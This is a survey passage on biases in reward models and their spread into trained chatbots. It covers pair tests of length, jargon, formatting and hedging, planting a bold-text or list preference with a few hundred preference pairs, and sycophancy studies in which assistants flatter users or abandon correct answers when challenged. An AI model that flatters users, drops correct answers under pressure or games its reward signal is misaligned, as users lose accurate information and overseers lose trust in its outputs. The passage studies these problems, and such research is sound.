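*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) uses the double rewrite to test five traits: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, by which the paper means many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. It illustrates jargon with two answers that make roughly the same claim about the benefits of exercise. The plain one reads "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." In the other, physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization."

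For each trait, the researchers took 100 questions and made a pair of answers to each. Three people judged every pair, and the majority decided. Four open reward models scored the same answers, and three general-purpose language models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) picked the better answer in each pair.

The study uses two measures, skew and miscalibration. Skew is the share of pairs in which a model favours the answer with more of the trait. Miscalibration is the share in which the model's choice conflicts with the human majority; the term does not refer to stated confidence here. A model can match people on skew and still conflict with them often. If people and the model each choose the flattering answer in 50 pairs out of 100, but never in the same pair, their skew is identical and the model's miscalibration is 100%.

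On average, the reward models chose the structured answer in 89.5% of pairs and the vague one in about 61%. They chose the verbose answer in 60.1% of pairs, compared with 33.7% for people, and the one with jargon in 47.5%, compared with 20.9% for people. Across all five traits, the models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The correlation between having more of a trait and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a strong reward model and −0.12 for people.

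These averages combine traits with very different results. People liked structure about as much as the reward models did, and the two conflicted in only about 15% of those pairs. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since two judges who each picked the structured answer 90% of the time at random would conflict in only 18% of pairs. In the sycophancy pairs, people chose the flattering answer about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. The language-model judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, which matters because developers often use such judges to label preferences.

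The reward models chose the answer with more jargon in fewer than half of the pairs, so they didn't favour jargon overall, but they penalised it much less than people did. They disagreed with people in more than 50% of these pairs. A judge that picked the answer with more jargon in a random 47.5% of pairs would have disagreed with people in about 49%. On this trait, the reward models' choices were almost no help in predicting what people would choose.

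The human judgements are also noisy. Agreement, scored as 100% for a unanimous vote and 67% for a two-to-one vote, averaged 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random between two answers would average 75%, though the comparison is rough because judges could also declare a tie. Some of the conflict on these two traits may therefore come from the human votes rather than from errors by the reward models. Agreement was highest for vagueness, at 85.7%, but the judges for that trait were three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about.

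The paper also repeats its instruction for undoing flattery where the instruction for undoing structure should be. This is probably a copying error, because pairs made with that instruction would hardly differ in structure.

### Where the preferences come from

All four reward models were trained on the same collection of preference pairs, Skywork, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the pairs. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could have learned to favour either trait from this data.

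In these ordinary pairs, however, traits occur together, so an answer full of technical terms may also show more expertise. When the researchers varied only jargon, people chose the answer with more jargon just 20.9% of the time. This suggests that jargon's small advantage in the training data came from something that accompanied it, but the evidence is tentative because the questions and labellers were different.

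The skew figures can't establish whether reward models exaggerate slight imbalances in their training data, as Bharadwaj and colleagues argue they may. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer that wins 65.5% of comparisons has a lead of 0.64 points. A reward model that learned exactly this lead for structure would score the structured answer higher in every pair that differed only in structure, so its skew would be 100%. The measured 89.5% is therefore compatible with a reward model that learned the imbalance accurately, or even understated it.

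The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by retraining the reward models. They took pairs in which neither answer had the trait and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They trained the models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per trait, mixing in some ordinary pairs for the structure and jargon traits. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed.

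Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where miscalibration fell by about 23 and 17 percentage points. It fell by 3 points for length and rose by about 5 for structure and 4 for sycophancy, but with around 100 pairs per trait, these three changes are within the margin of error. A rise would make sense for structure and sycophancy, because the reward models already chose those answers no more often than people did, and the new pairs pushed that rate further down. Every new pair put the trait in the losing answer, so the training would have taught a reward model to avoid the trait whatever had caused the original preference. Its partial success is therefore little evidence about that cause.

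Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorise individual pairs of answers. They used two collections of conversations in which people had rated the answers, PRISM and Community, and trained small reward models on 25 overlapping subsets of each. Each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets, so they could compare how well models judged it with and without training on it. They call the difference memorisation. If models trained on a pair favour the right answer with 95% probability, and models not trained on it do so with 40%, the pair's memorisation score is 0.55.

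On unseen pairs, the reward models relied heavily on length and on whether the answer did what the user asked. When the preferred answer was the shorter one or a refusal, the models tended to rank the pair correctly only if they had trained on it. In PRISM, the preferred answers in the most memorised group were brief, and some were a single word. This fits what Singhal and colleagues suspected, that their reward models had learned an easy rule about length.

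Memorisation in PRISM was also strongly linked to which of 21 language models had written the answers. This link reflects how the dataset was built and won't help a reward model judge answers from a new model. Sycophancy explained little of the reward models' performance. Verhoeven and colleagues stress that these results are associations, so they don't show that length itself drove the scores.

Some preferences may come from pretraining rather than from the labels. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama at first lean towards words about agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma lean towards words about communion, such as warmth. The difference shrinks during reward training, but a clear gap remained in one family of reward models after more than 630,000 preference pairs.

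### Reward models that penalise length and doubt

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested an older reward model built on DeBERTa and four newer ones that score near the top of a public leaderboard. For the length test, they used school maths problems, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tried each problem 100 times, and the researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution for each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The same model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words.

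Padding the correct solution changed how often each of the five reward models picked it over the incorrect one, which should not happen if a model ignores length.

| Reward model | Picks correct solution, concise | Picks correct solution, padded | Padded, after linear correction | Accuracy lost when correct answer expresses doubt | Backs a user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% | 9.4 points | 63% |
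| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% | 30.6 points | 43% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance on concise solutions, so its 83.7% accuracy on padded ones mostly reflects their length. The newer reward models had the opposite bias. AllenAI-Llama-8B was 25 points less accurate when the correct solution was padded, so it often preferred a concise wrong solution to a long right one. The newer models' developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues argue that this overcorrected.

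Some of the penalty may have been for bad padding, since a small model wrote it and may have introduced mistakes. The padding was also added in a single rewrite, with no second rewrite to cancel out incidental changes. The direction of the bias also depends on the test. Skywork-Llama-8B penalised padding in maths, but its scores tended to rise with length on the more varied questions of RewardBench 2 (a rank correlation of 0.27), where longer answers may have been better. It is no longer safe to generalise that reward models prefer long answers, and a policy that still writes too much may have learned to do so from something other than its reward model.

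The test of doubt covered maths, general knowledge and reasoning questions. The researchers compared answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" with answers that just stated the result. A reward model can reasonably score a correct answer somewhat lower for hedging, since a user would rather have a direct correct answer. But a hedged correct answer should still score higher than a wrong one, and hedging should raise the score of a wrong answer.

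The reward models mostly failed both requirements. When the correct answer expressed doubt, they picked it over a wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. When both answers were wrong, they usually favoured the direct one. Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the hedged version of a wrong maths answer only 0.7% of the time. The penalty depended little on whether the models could identify the right answer. When they couldn't, the newer models still usually preferred the direct version, although AllenAI-Llama-8B did the reverse on one set of questions. The test used a single, strongly worded expression of doubt, so the penalty might be smaller for a milder hedge.

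To correct these biases without retraining, Fein and colleagues edited the reward models' internal representations. Before giving a score, a reward model turns the answer into a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over padded correct answers and over concise ones, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction, p, that stands for verbosity. They then removed that direction from every new answer before scoring it:

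corrected h = h − (p · h) p

The term p · h measures how far the answer points in the direction of verbosity. If it is zero, the correction changes nothing.

With this correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost on padded solutions. DeBERTa fell back to roughly chance. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2 points, which could be noise. The same method, with a direction for doubt, limited every reward model's loss on hedged correct answers to at most 1.8 points. It also reduced a preference for answers in particular positions in a list of options, though not in every model. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% with the corrections for length, doubt and position combined.

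The correction didn't work for sycophancy. For this test, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to questions that the reward model could already judge correctly. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models backed it 24–63% of the time. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without side effects, such as making the reward models less likely to back users who were right. A reward model has to detect when a user's suggestion is correct, and that signal seems to overlap with the tendency to agree.

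Fein and colleagues also report that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. They measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers was to one language model compared with nine others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in size but reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models, which corresponds to 4–16% of the variation in how the answers ranked. They treat this as contamination of the reward. But these were ordinary answers rather than counterfactual pairs, so answers in the style of a stronger model may score well because they are better, just as longer answers may.

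### From the reward model to the policy

All these tests measure which traits a reward model rewards. Neither *RATE* nor the study by Fein and colleagues involved training a policy to see what it would learn.

Skew is a particularly poor guide to how much more common a trait will become, because it ignores the size of the difference in score. Suppose answers with a trait always score 0.05 points higher than those without it. The skew is 100%, but at a pressure of 2, a trait that starts in 20% of answers would rise only to about 22%. If the difference were one point, the skew would still be 100%, but the trait would rise to 65%.

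Experiments with deliberately biased preference data show that biases in the reward can reach the policy. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also found this in *BiasReducer*, where they trained Qwen3-4B with a reward model before and after editing out several of its biases. Average response length rose from 274 words to 331 with the original reward model and to 285 with the edited one.

But a bias in a pair test doesn't always have the expected effect on the trained policy. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO, using the same Skywork-Llama-8B reward model that had lost 27.1 points of accuracy when correct answers expressed doubt. The policy's stated confidence stayed at its starting level, although the pair test suggested it would rise. When the researchers added a length penalty, the answers got shorter, as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered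 fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. The policy's confidence therefore had room to rise, but the reward model alone did not raise it. Stated confidence is a different measure from the opening phrase in the pair test, so the results don't contradict each other, but the pair test would not have predicted which run produced an overconfident model.

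## Lists, bold text and emojis: planting a formatting bias and watching it spread

A pair test can show that a reward model favours a trait, but not where the preference came from or how it will affect a trained model. Researchers can trace a formatting bias from the preference data to the trained model's answers. Chat models format their answers in markdown, a plain-text notation in which asterisks make text bold and hash signs make headers, so a program can count the formatting. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) planted a preference for bold text and lists in a set of preference pairs, then followed it into a reward model and into the answers of models trained against that reward model.

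### What people, GPT-4 and reward models prefer

Zhang and colleagues began with existing preference data, made up of pairs of preferred and rejected answers. About 50,000 of the pairs came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. Lists appeared in 38.8% of the answers that users preferred and 31.7% of those they rejected. Bold text appeared in 7.6% and 4.5%, respectively. Emojis and links were rare, and almost as common in the rejected answers as in the preferred ones.

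The gaps were larger on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 is the judge. Bold text appeared in 42.8% of the preferred answers and 16.8% of the rejected ones. This is weak evidence for Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that GPT-4 favours formatting more than people do, because every answer in AlpacaEval competes against one that GPT-4 wrote. If GPT-4 often uses bold text and usually wins because its answers are better, bold text will be common among the winners even if it doesn't affect the verdict.

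Counterfactual pairs avoid this problem. For each kind of formatting, the researchers built 200 pairs, each containing an answer that used the formatting and the same answer with it removed. GPT-4 and six open models trained to judge answers then compared the two versions. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the formatted version won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Judge | Bold | Lists | Links | Emojis |
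|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 87.25 | 86.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 75 | 97.25 |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3 | 97 | 93.5 | 84.75 | 70.5 |
| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 27 | 55 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 64.5 | 15 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 62 | 28 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 58 | 26.5 |

Six of the seven judges favoured bold text, most of them almost every time. They disagreed about emojis, which Skywork-Critic nearly always preferred and FsfairX nearly always rejected. Two of the figures for lists are uncertain because the paper's breakdown into wins, ties and losses implies different values, 71% for GPT-4 and 82% for Zephyr.

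Zhang and colleagues treat anything other than 50% as bias. That is too strict for lists, since a recipe can be harder to follow when its steps aren't in a list. People did not judge these pairs, but in the test by Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and people liked them about as much.

A better sign of bias is a judge that reverses its preference when only the formatting changes. Zhang and colleagues describe a question about the length of a 60-metre building's shadow when the sun is 22° above the horizon. Both answers gave the correct length, about 148.5 metres, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other answer in bold, without changing its words, GPT-4 preferred that one instead. They give only two such cases, so it is unclear how often this happens.

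FsfairX's preferences closely match its training data, a collection of 700,000 pairs. Zhang and colleagues tested six features, the four in the table plus exclamation marks and openings such as "Sure". FsfairX favoured every feature that was more common in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones and disfavoured every feature that was less common, even though some of the differences were tiny. Emojis, for example, appeared in 0.49% of preferred answers and 0.61% of rejected ones, yet FsfairX chose the version with emojis in only 15% of pairs. Zephyr matches its training data less closely. Bold text was slightly more common in the preferred answers it was trained on, but Zephyr usually chose the version without it.

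### Planting the preference

To test whether the data can cause such a preference, the researchers took about 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, whose answers GPT-4 had rated, and deleted the samples that contained the formatting under study so that the data would not already favor it. They then added a small number of pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the rejected answer was the same text without it. They trained a reward model on the mixture, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tested it on their 200 counterfactual pairs.

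| Planted pairs | Share of the data | Bold version wins | List version wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| About 100 | 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| About 250 | 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| About 500 | 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| About 1,000 | 1.40% | not reported | 79.5% |

About a hundred pairs were enough to give the reward model a clear preference for lists, but a preference for bold text took more pairs. With 200 test pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so chance could explain the rise from 57.5% to 61.0% but not the rise to 88.0%.

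The planted pairs had an unusually strong effect for two reasons. First, the answers in each planted pair differed only in formatting and the formatted one always won, so the reward model didn't have to infer which of many differences mattered, as it does with an ordinary pair. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, no finite score gap fits a trait that wins every time, so each pass over such a pair pushes the two scores further apart. Second, the researchers had deleted the ordinary pairs that might have contradicted the planted ones. A few hundred pairs with a milder bias, in a dataset full of formatted answers, would probably have less effect.

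Ordinary data can also produce the preference without planting. When the researchers left the formatted answers in UltraFeedback and added nothing, the reward model chose the bold version in 89.0% of test pairs and the list version in 92.5%, stronger preferences than any they had planted. Deleting every pair with bold text or a list brought both figures close to 50%, so the preference came mainly from the UltraFeedback pairs rather than the underlying Llama model. Because GPT-4 rated those answers, the preference may reflect how GPT-4 rates answers more than how people do.

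The deletion removed 57% of the pairs, and the resulting reward model was worse at judging answers in general, so some of the change may reflect a weaker model. In a second method, the researchers kept the data and trained the reward model to give two scores that together explain the preferences. They penalised any correlation between the first score and the amount of formatting. The first score was higher for the answer with bold text in 50.5% of pairs and for the answer with lists in 53.0%, and its accuracy on RewardBench was about the same as before.

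Retraining against other biases did not remove the formatting bias. OffsetBias is a version of FsfairX retrained to correct several biases, though not formatting. The preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### From the reward model to the answers

Best-of-N sampling increased formatting modestly. Llama-3-8B-Instruct used bold text in 42.8% of its answers and lists in 57.1%. The researchers had it write up to 256 answers to each prompt and kept the one scored highest by a reward model with both preferences planted in it. The shares rose to 51.9% and 64.4%. If formatted answers had always outscored the rest, far fewer than 256 attempts would have brought both shares close to 100%. The reward model scored the bold version higher in 83% of its test pairs, so bold text must have raised scores only slightly compared with other differences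 between answers. It's also possible that Llama formats its answers to some questions almost every time and to others almost never, so the answers to any one of those questions would differ little in formatting.

Training had a larger effect. For the main experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from an SFT model that hardly ever used bold text, and trained it with the same reward model in three ways. In ordinary DPO, the SFT model wrote several answers to each of the 60,000 prompts in a single pass, the reward model picked the best and worst answer to each prompt, and the model was trained on those pairs. In iterative DPO, they split the prompts into three rounds, and the latest version of the model wrote the answers for each round. The third method was PPO. The last two rows of the table show reference models from earlier work, which started from the same SFT model but were trained with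 reward models that had no planted bias.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.37% | 27.0% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% |
| Iterative DPO, nothing planted | 41.5% | 48.7% | 31.3% |
| PPO, nothing planted | 7.9% | 57.4% | 33.4% |

Iterative DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99, and ordinary DPO by about 12. The difference arises because the model keeps writing new answers during iterative DPO. The amount of training data doesn't explain it, since the first round, with 20,000 prompts, produced about as much formatting as ordinary DPO did with 60,000. An SFT model that uses bold text in one answer out of 270 gives the reward model few chances to reward it, but after one round there are many more. Each round also measures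 drift from the previous round's model rather than the original, which adds to the optimisation pressure.

The models' win rate against GPT-4's answers on AlpacaEval 2 also tripled under iterative DPO, and their accuracy on school maths problems rose from 76.9% to 80.5%. AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length but not for bold text, so part of the higher win rate may come from the formatting.

The last two rows limit what the experiment can show. The model with the most bold text learned from a reward model with no planted preference, so heavy formatting doesn't require one. Zhang and colleagues also did not run iterative DPO or PPO with their own clean reward model, so they cannot tell how much of the rise came from the planted pairs.

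A smaller experiment did include that control. The researchers ran ordinary DPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with four reward models, one clean and three with planted preferences. Formatting increased in all four runs. But compared with the clean reward model, planting a preference for bold text produced more bold text, and planting preferences for bold text and lists produced more of both. The runs had the same starting model, prompts and algorithm, so pretraining, SFT examples and system prompts can't explain the differences between them. Planting a preference therefore gives stronger evidence than observing that a finished chat model uses a lot of bold text, which could result from any of those causes.

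These results are evidence of what a biased reward can do in models with 8 billion parameters, not of what happened inside ChatGPT or Claude. The developers of ChatGPT and Claude have not published the preference data or reward models used to train them. Public remarks suggest that companies adjust style deliberately. Willison (2025) quotes an OpenAI announcement that lists "Fewer emojis" among the changes in an update to GPT-4o. He also quotes LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, describing a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on its leaderboard as customised "to optimize for human preference". It is unclear from either remark which part of training produced or removed the emojis.

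### Separating style from substance in real votes

Chatbot Arena's votes are the best public evidence of whether formatting sways ordinary users. The site's leaderboard applies the Bradley-Terry formula to models instead of single answers. Each model gets a strength, and the difference between two strengths predicts how often one beats the other. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added the style of the two answers to the formula:

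log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + w₁ × length gap + w₂ × header gap + w₃ × bold gap + w₄ × list gap

Each gap measures how much more of the feature A's answer has than B's. The regression estimates the strengths and the four weights together from all the votes. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which is a lead of 0.41 in log-odds, and its longer and more heavily formatted answers account for 0.25 of that lead. The remaining lead is 0.16, so the model would win about 54% of votes if both wrote in the same style.

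The method can separate the two because a model's style varies from answer to answer. If a model wins more often when its answer has more bold text than usual, the regression attributes the difference to the bold text. If it wins equally often either way, the regression attributes its wins to the model's strength.

Li and colleagues wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than people's experience of it suggested. They suggest that style explains both. The ranking changed after they corrected for style, and they describe its effect as strong.

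Zhang and colleagues obtained a similar result without votes. They ranked eight models with an ordinary reward model, then again with one they had corrected for bold text and lists. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third place to first, and Llama-3-70B fell from second to fifth. All four Llama models dropped, while the Claude and GPT-4 models rose.

The regression still can't prove that users vote for formatting itself. A model may use more headers and lists when it has more to say, and users may be voting for the extra content. The style weights would then include some of the effect of quality, and the corrected ranking would penalise models whose answers are both well organised and good. LMArena later extended the method to emojis and to the positive or negative tone of an answer. Arena's *sentiment control* notes that the analysis is observational and that positive answers may be better answers.

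### Formatting that arrives before preference training

If users and judges reward formatting, preference optimisation should increase it, but may not have introduced it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 18 current models on open-ended questions, after removing requests for a particular format from the prompts. They measured how often two answers to the same question differed in whether they used a given kind of formatting.

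| | Two answers from the same model | Answers from different models |
|---|---|---|
| One has a header, the other has none | 8.0% | 40.4% |
| One has a list, the other has none | 7.2% | 16.1% |
| One has bold or italic text, the other has none | 7.3% | 23.5% |

Each model is consistent in its use of headers, but models differ from one another. Pretraining text is unlikely to explain these differences, since developers draw on much the same internet. Between 2024 and 2026, differences in whether models use lists shrank by about 40%, but differences in header use did not clearly change.

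To see when these habits form, Qiu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 after SFT, after DPO and after a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They report that many of the differences between the two models became pronounced during SFT. By the end of training, the models differed even more in their use of headers but less in the number of list items per hundred words.

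These results measure differences between two models, not how much either one formats. If both use headers at random in 5% of answers, they will differ in about 10% of cases. If both rise to 40%, they will differ in 48% of cases, although their habits are still identical. A growing difference in header use could therefore mean that the two recipes reward different things, or that both reward headers but neither model always uses them.

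The comparison with the base models is even less reliable. To get these models to answer at all, Qiu and colleagues began each prompt with three example questions and answers. Models tend to use more bold text when the examples contain it, so each base model was run twice, once with formatted examples and once with the same examples stripped of formatting. One example, which gives "Slow and Calm" as the opposite of the film title "Fast and Furious", appears with bold labels in one version and without them in the other. Neither version gives a neutral measure of how much formatting the base model uses on its own.

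The choice of examples also affected how many answers were usable. The researchers discarded 24% of the OLMo 3 base model's answers with plain examples and 9% with formatted ones. These rates were mostly higher than those for the trained models. The researchers treat the base models as a reference point, not a comparable training stage. That is sensible, but it weakens the claim that the habits emerged during SFT, because only the base models can show whether the habits existed before it.

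Even if SFT introduced these formatting habits, a reward may have contributed indirectly. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the SFT examples for the OLMo 3 model that answers without first reasoning include text from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, so some of the formatting may come from OpenAI's training. The DPO stage uses some pairs that a GPT model judged, so a change at that stage may also reflect a GPT model's preferences.

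Karouzos and colleagues also show how much the result of a stage comparison depends on the data. They measured the variety of a model's answers, not their formatting, in two lines of OLMo 3 that went through the same sequence of stages. The reasoning line lost 62% of the base model's variety during SFT and 4% during DPO, while the other line lost 38% and 23%. Neither line alone would show what SFT or DPO does in general, and the same caution applies to measurements of headers and lists.

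### A base model that used more markdown

In one small comparison, an instruct model used less formatting than its base model, contrary to the usual account. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, and counted headings, bullet points, bold text and numbered lists. The base model produced 28 in 8,186 words, and the instruct model produced 5 in 9,241. Freeburg attributes the drop to RLHF, but the instruct model had also been through SFT, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

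The counts are also small enough that one or two essays could have produced most of the difference. For example, a base model might finish an essay and then continue with the rest of an imaginary web page, including its headings. Freeburg's figures also vary a lot between tests. In a separate test on ten essay topics, the same instruct model produced 1.91 features per 1,000 words, more than three times its rate in this comparison, though still below the base model's 3.4.

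The amount of formatting also depends on the task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, from the previous release of the same family, used lists in 57% of its answers in the best-of-N experiment, where the prompts were mostly questions and requests. An essay calls for paragraphs, so a model that has learned to follow instructions may use less formatting in essays and more elsewhere. The essay result still shows that a model can learn to use markdown from pretraining alone, and that later training doesn't always make it use more.

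Freeburg focuses mainly on the em dash, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing. He suggests that it is a remnant of markdown, because models learn from formatted text to mark boundaries with dashes. In his account, models keep using em dashes when told to avoid formatting because the em dash is also ordinary punctuation. In tests on twelve chat models, an instruction to write plain prose removed nearly all the markdown, but its effect on em dashes varied. GPT-4.1's rate fell only from 10.6 to 9.1 per 1,000 words, while Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 9.1 to 0.2. The two Llama models used none. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

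The rate differs between companies, and it fell after GPT-4.1, to 1.4 in the later GPT-5.4. Both facts suggest that training after pretraining largely sets the rate. The evidence for a link to markdown is weaker. Models with more markdown in their essays tended to use more em dashes, with a correlation of about 0.57 across the twelve, but developers who reward a polished look could be getting both. The Llama base model used the most markdown in its own comparison but wrote only four em dashes in ten essays. Freeburg acknowledges that the theory is hard to test, because a high rate counts as training amplifying the tendency and a low rate as training suppressing it. He proposes a stronger test on models pretrained on text with very little markdown, which should use few em dashes even before further training if the theory is right.

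## Sycophantic agreement: from preference data to the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Researchers test for sycophancy by asking a model the same question with and without a hint about what the user would like to hear, and checking whether the answer changes. A program can't count sycophancy the way it counts words or bullet points, because agreeing with a user is often the right thing to do.

In 2021, before ChatGPT's release, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that human feedback might encourage this behaviour. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues found in multiple-choice tests that RLHF-trained models echoed the views of users who introduced themselves in the prompt. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial assistants on more ordinary requests, then looked for the cause in the preference data.

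### Five assistants, four kinds of request

The assistants were Claude 1.3 and Claude 2 from Anthropic, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and Llama 2 70B Chat from Meta.

One task asked assistants to comment on a maths solution, an argument or a poem. Sometimes the user claimed to like the text or to have written it, and sometimes to dislike it. The assistants were kinder to text the user claimed to like and harsher on text the user claimed to dislike. When a user said they liked an explanation of why the sun looks white from space, Claude 2 called it "a strong scientific argument". When a user said they disliked the same explanation, Claude 2 found "a flawed premise" in it and wrongly denied that sunlight contains a mix of all visible colours.

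In another task, the assistant answered a factual question and the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 changed its answer 32% of the time and Claude 1.3 86% of the time. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions, and its accuracy fell by 27% on average. Some of that loss would occur without sycophancy, because a model that is mostly right and changes its answers at random will lose more correct answers than it gains. Random changes are a weaker explanation for why it apologised for correct answers.

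In the remaining tasks, the user's prompt contained a specific error. When users suggested a wrong answer but added that they were really not sure, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected most and GPT-4 least. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, such as John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, the assistants often used the wrong name in their analysis, although they could identify the real author when asked.

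The tests show that sycophancy was common among assistants trained with pretraining, SFT and human feedback. Developers had trained all five assistants on human feedback, so the tests had no comparison model to isolate the effect of that feedback. Anthropic's web summary of the study, *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023), calls sycophancy "a general behavior of RLHF models", but the paper's own phrase, "AI assistants", fits the evidence better.

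### What labellers rewarded

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset to find out what the training data encouraged. They had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. Each feature was scored +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal. They then used these scores to predict the labeller's choice with a regression like the one later applied to Chatbot Arena's votes. On new pairs it predicted the choice correctly 71.3% of the time, nearly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data (about 72%).

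Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of a win, though an authoritative tone predicted better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, but at a pressure of 4, a preference of that size would increase the share of answers with a trait from 20% to about 40%.

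The belief-matching feature has two weaknesses as a measure of sycophancy. First, GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", so giving a vegetarian a recipe without meat would count as a match. Second, the reported effect combines separate features for views the user stated and views the user implied, because the regression could not separate their effects reliably. Combining them makes it easier to outrank single features.

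A more direct test used 266 common misconceptions. In each case a user stated the misconception and asked for a comment, and the researchers compared three replies: a brief correction written by a person, a longer correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the persuasive agreement above the brief correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the longer correction above the agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreement higher 45% of the time.

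The comparison was deliberately uneven. To test whether a reward model could resist very skilled flattery, the researchers generated 4,096 agreeing replies to each misconception and kept the one that a similar reward model scored highest. They did not select the corrections this way. The 95% figure is therefore weak evidence about agreement itself, since a polished explanation was competing with a bare correction. The 45% figure is better evidence, but a misconception counted as hard if Claude 2 rated it as probably true, and the hardest group includes debatable claims, such as that learning music helps boost your thinking. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 266 misconceptions may be true.

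Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of replies, one agreeing with the misconception and the other correcting it at greater length. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The workers were not the users who held the misconceptions, so the agreeing replies did not flatter them. When they chose the wrong reply, it was presumably because they couldn't tell it was wrong. Labellers can therefore reward sycophancy without enjoying it, and hiring more of the same labellers would not fix that.

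### Mixed results under optimisation

Sharma and colleagues tested whether optimising against a reward model increases sycophancy. They first used best-of-N sampling, in which the reward model picked the best of up to 32 answers from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As N grew, Claude adopted users' wrong answers and repeated their mistakes about poets less often.

The researchers repeated the test with the same reward model, but began each conversation with an exchange in which the user asked for honest answers and the assistant agreed to give them. The reward model then consistently picked less sycophantic answers. In another test, they instructed the policy to be sycophantic and had the reward model choose among 4,096 of its replies to the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen replies were sycophantic, compared with about 25% if a perfect judge had chosen from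 the same replies.

Reinforcement learning gave a different pattern. During Claude 2's training, the model gave more biased feedback and repeated more mistakes about poets, but its tendency to adopt a suggested answer did not clearly grow. Best-of-N with the same reward model had made the mistakes about poets rarer. In an older 52-billion-parameter assistant, trained with another reward model, biased feedback and the adoption of suggested answers increased, while mistakes about poets showed no clear trend. Only biased feedback rose in both runs.

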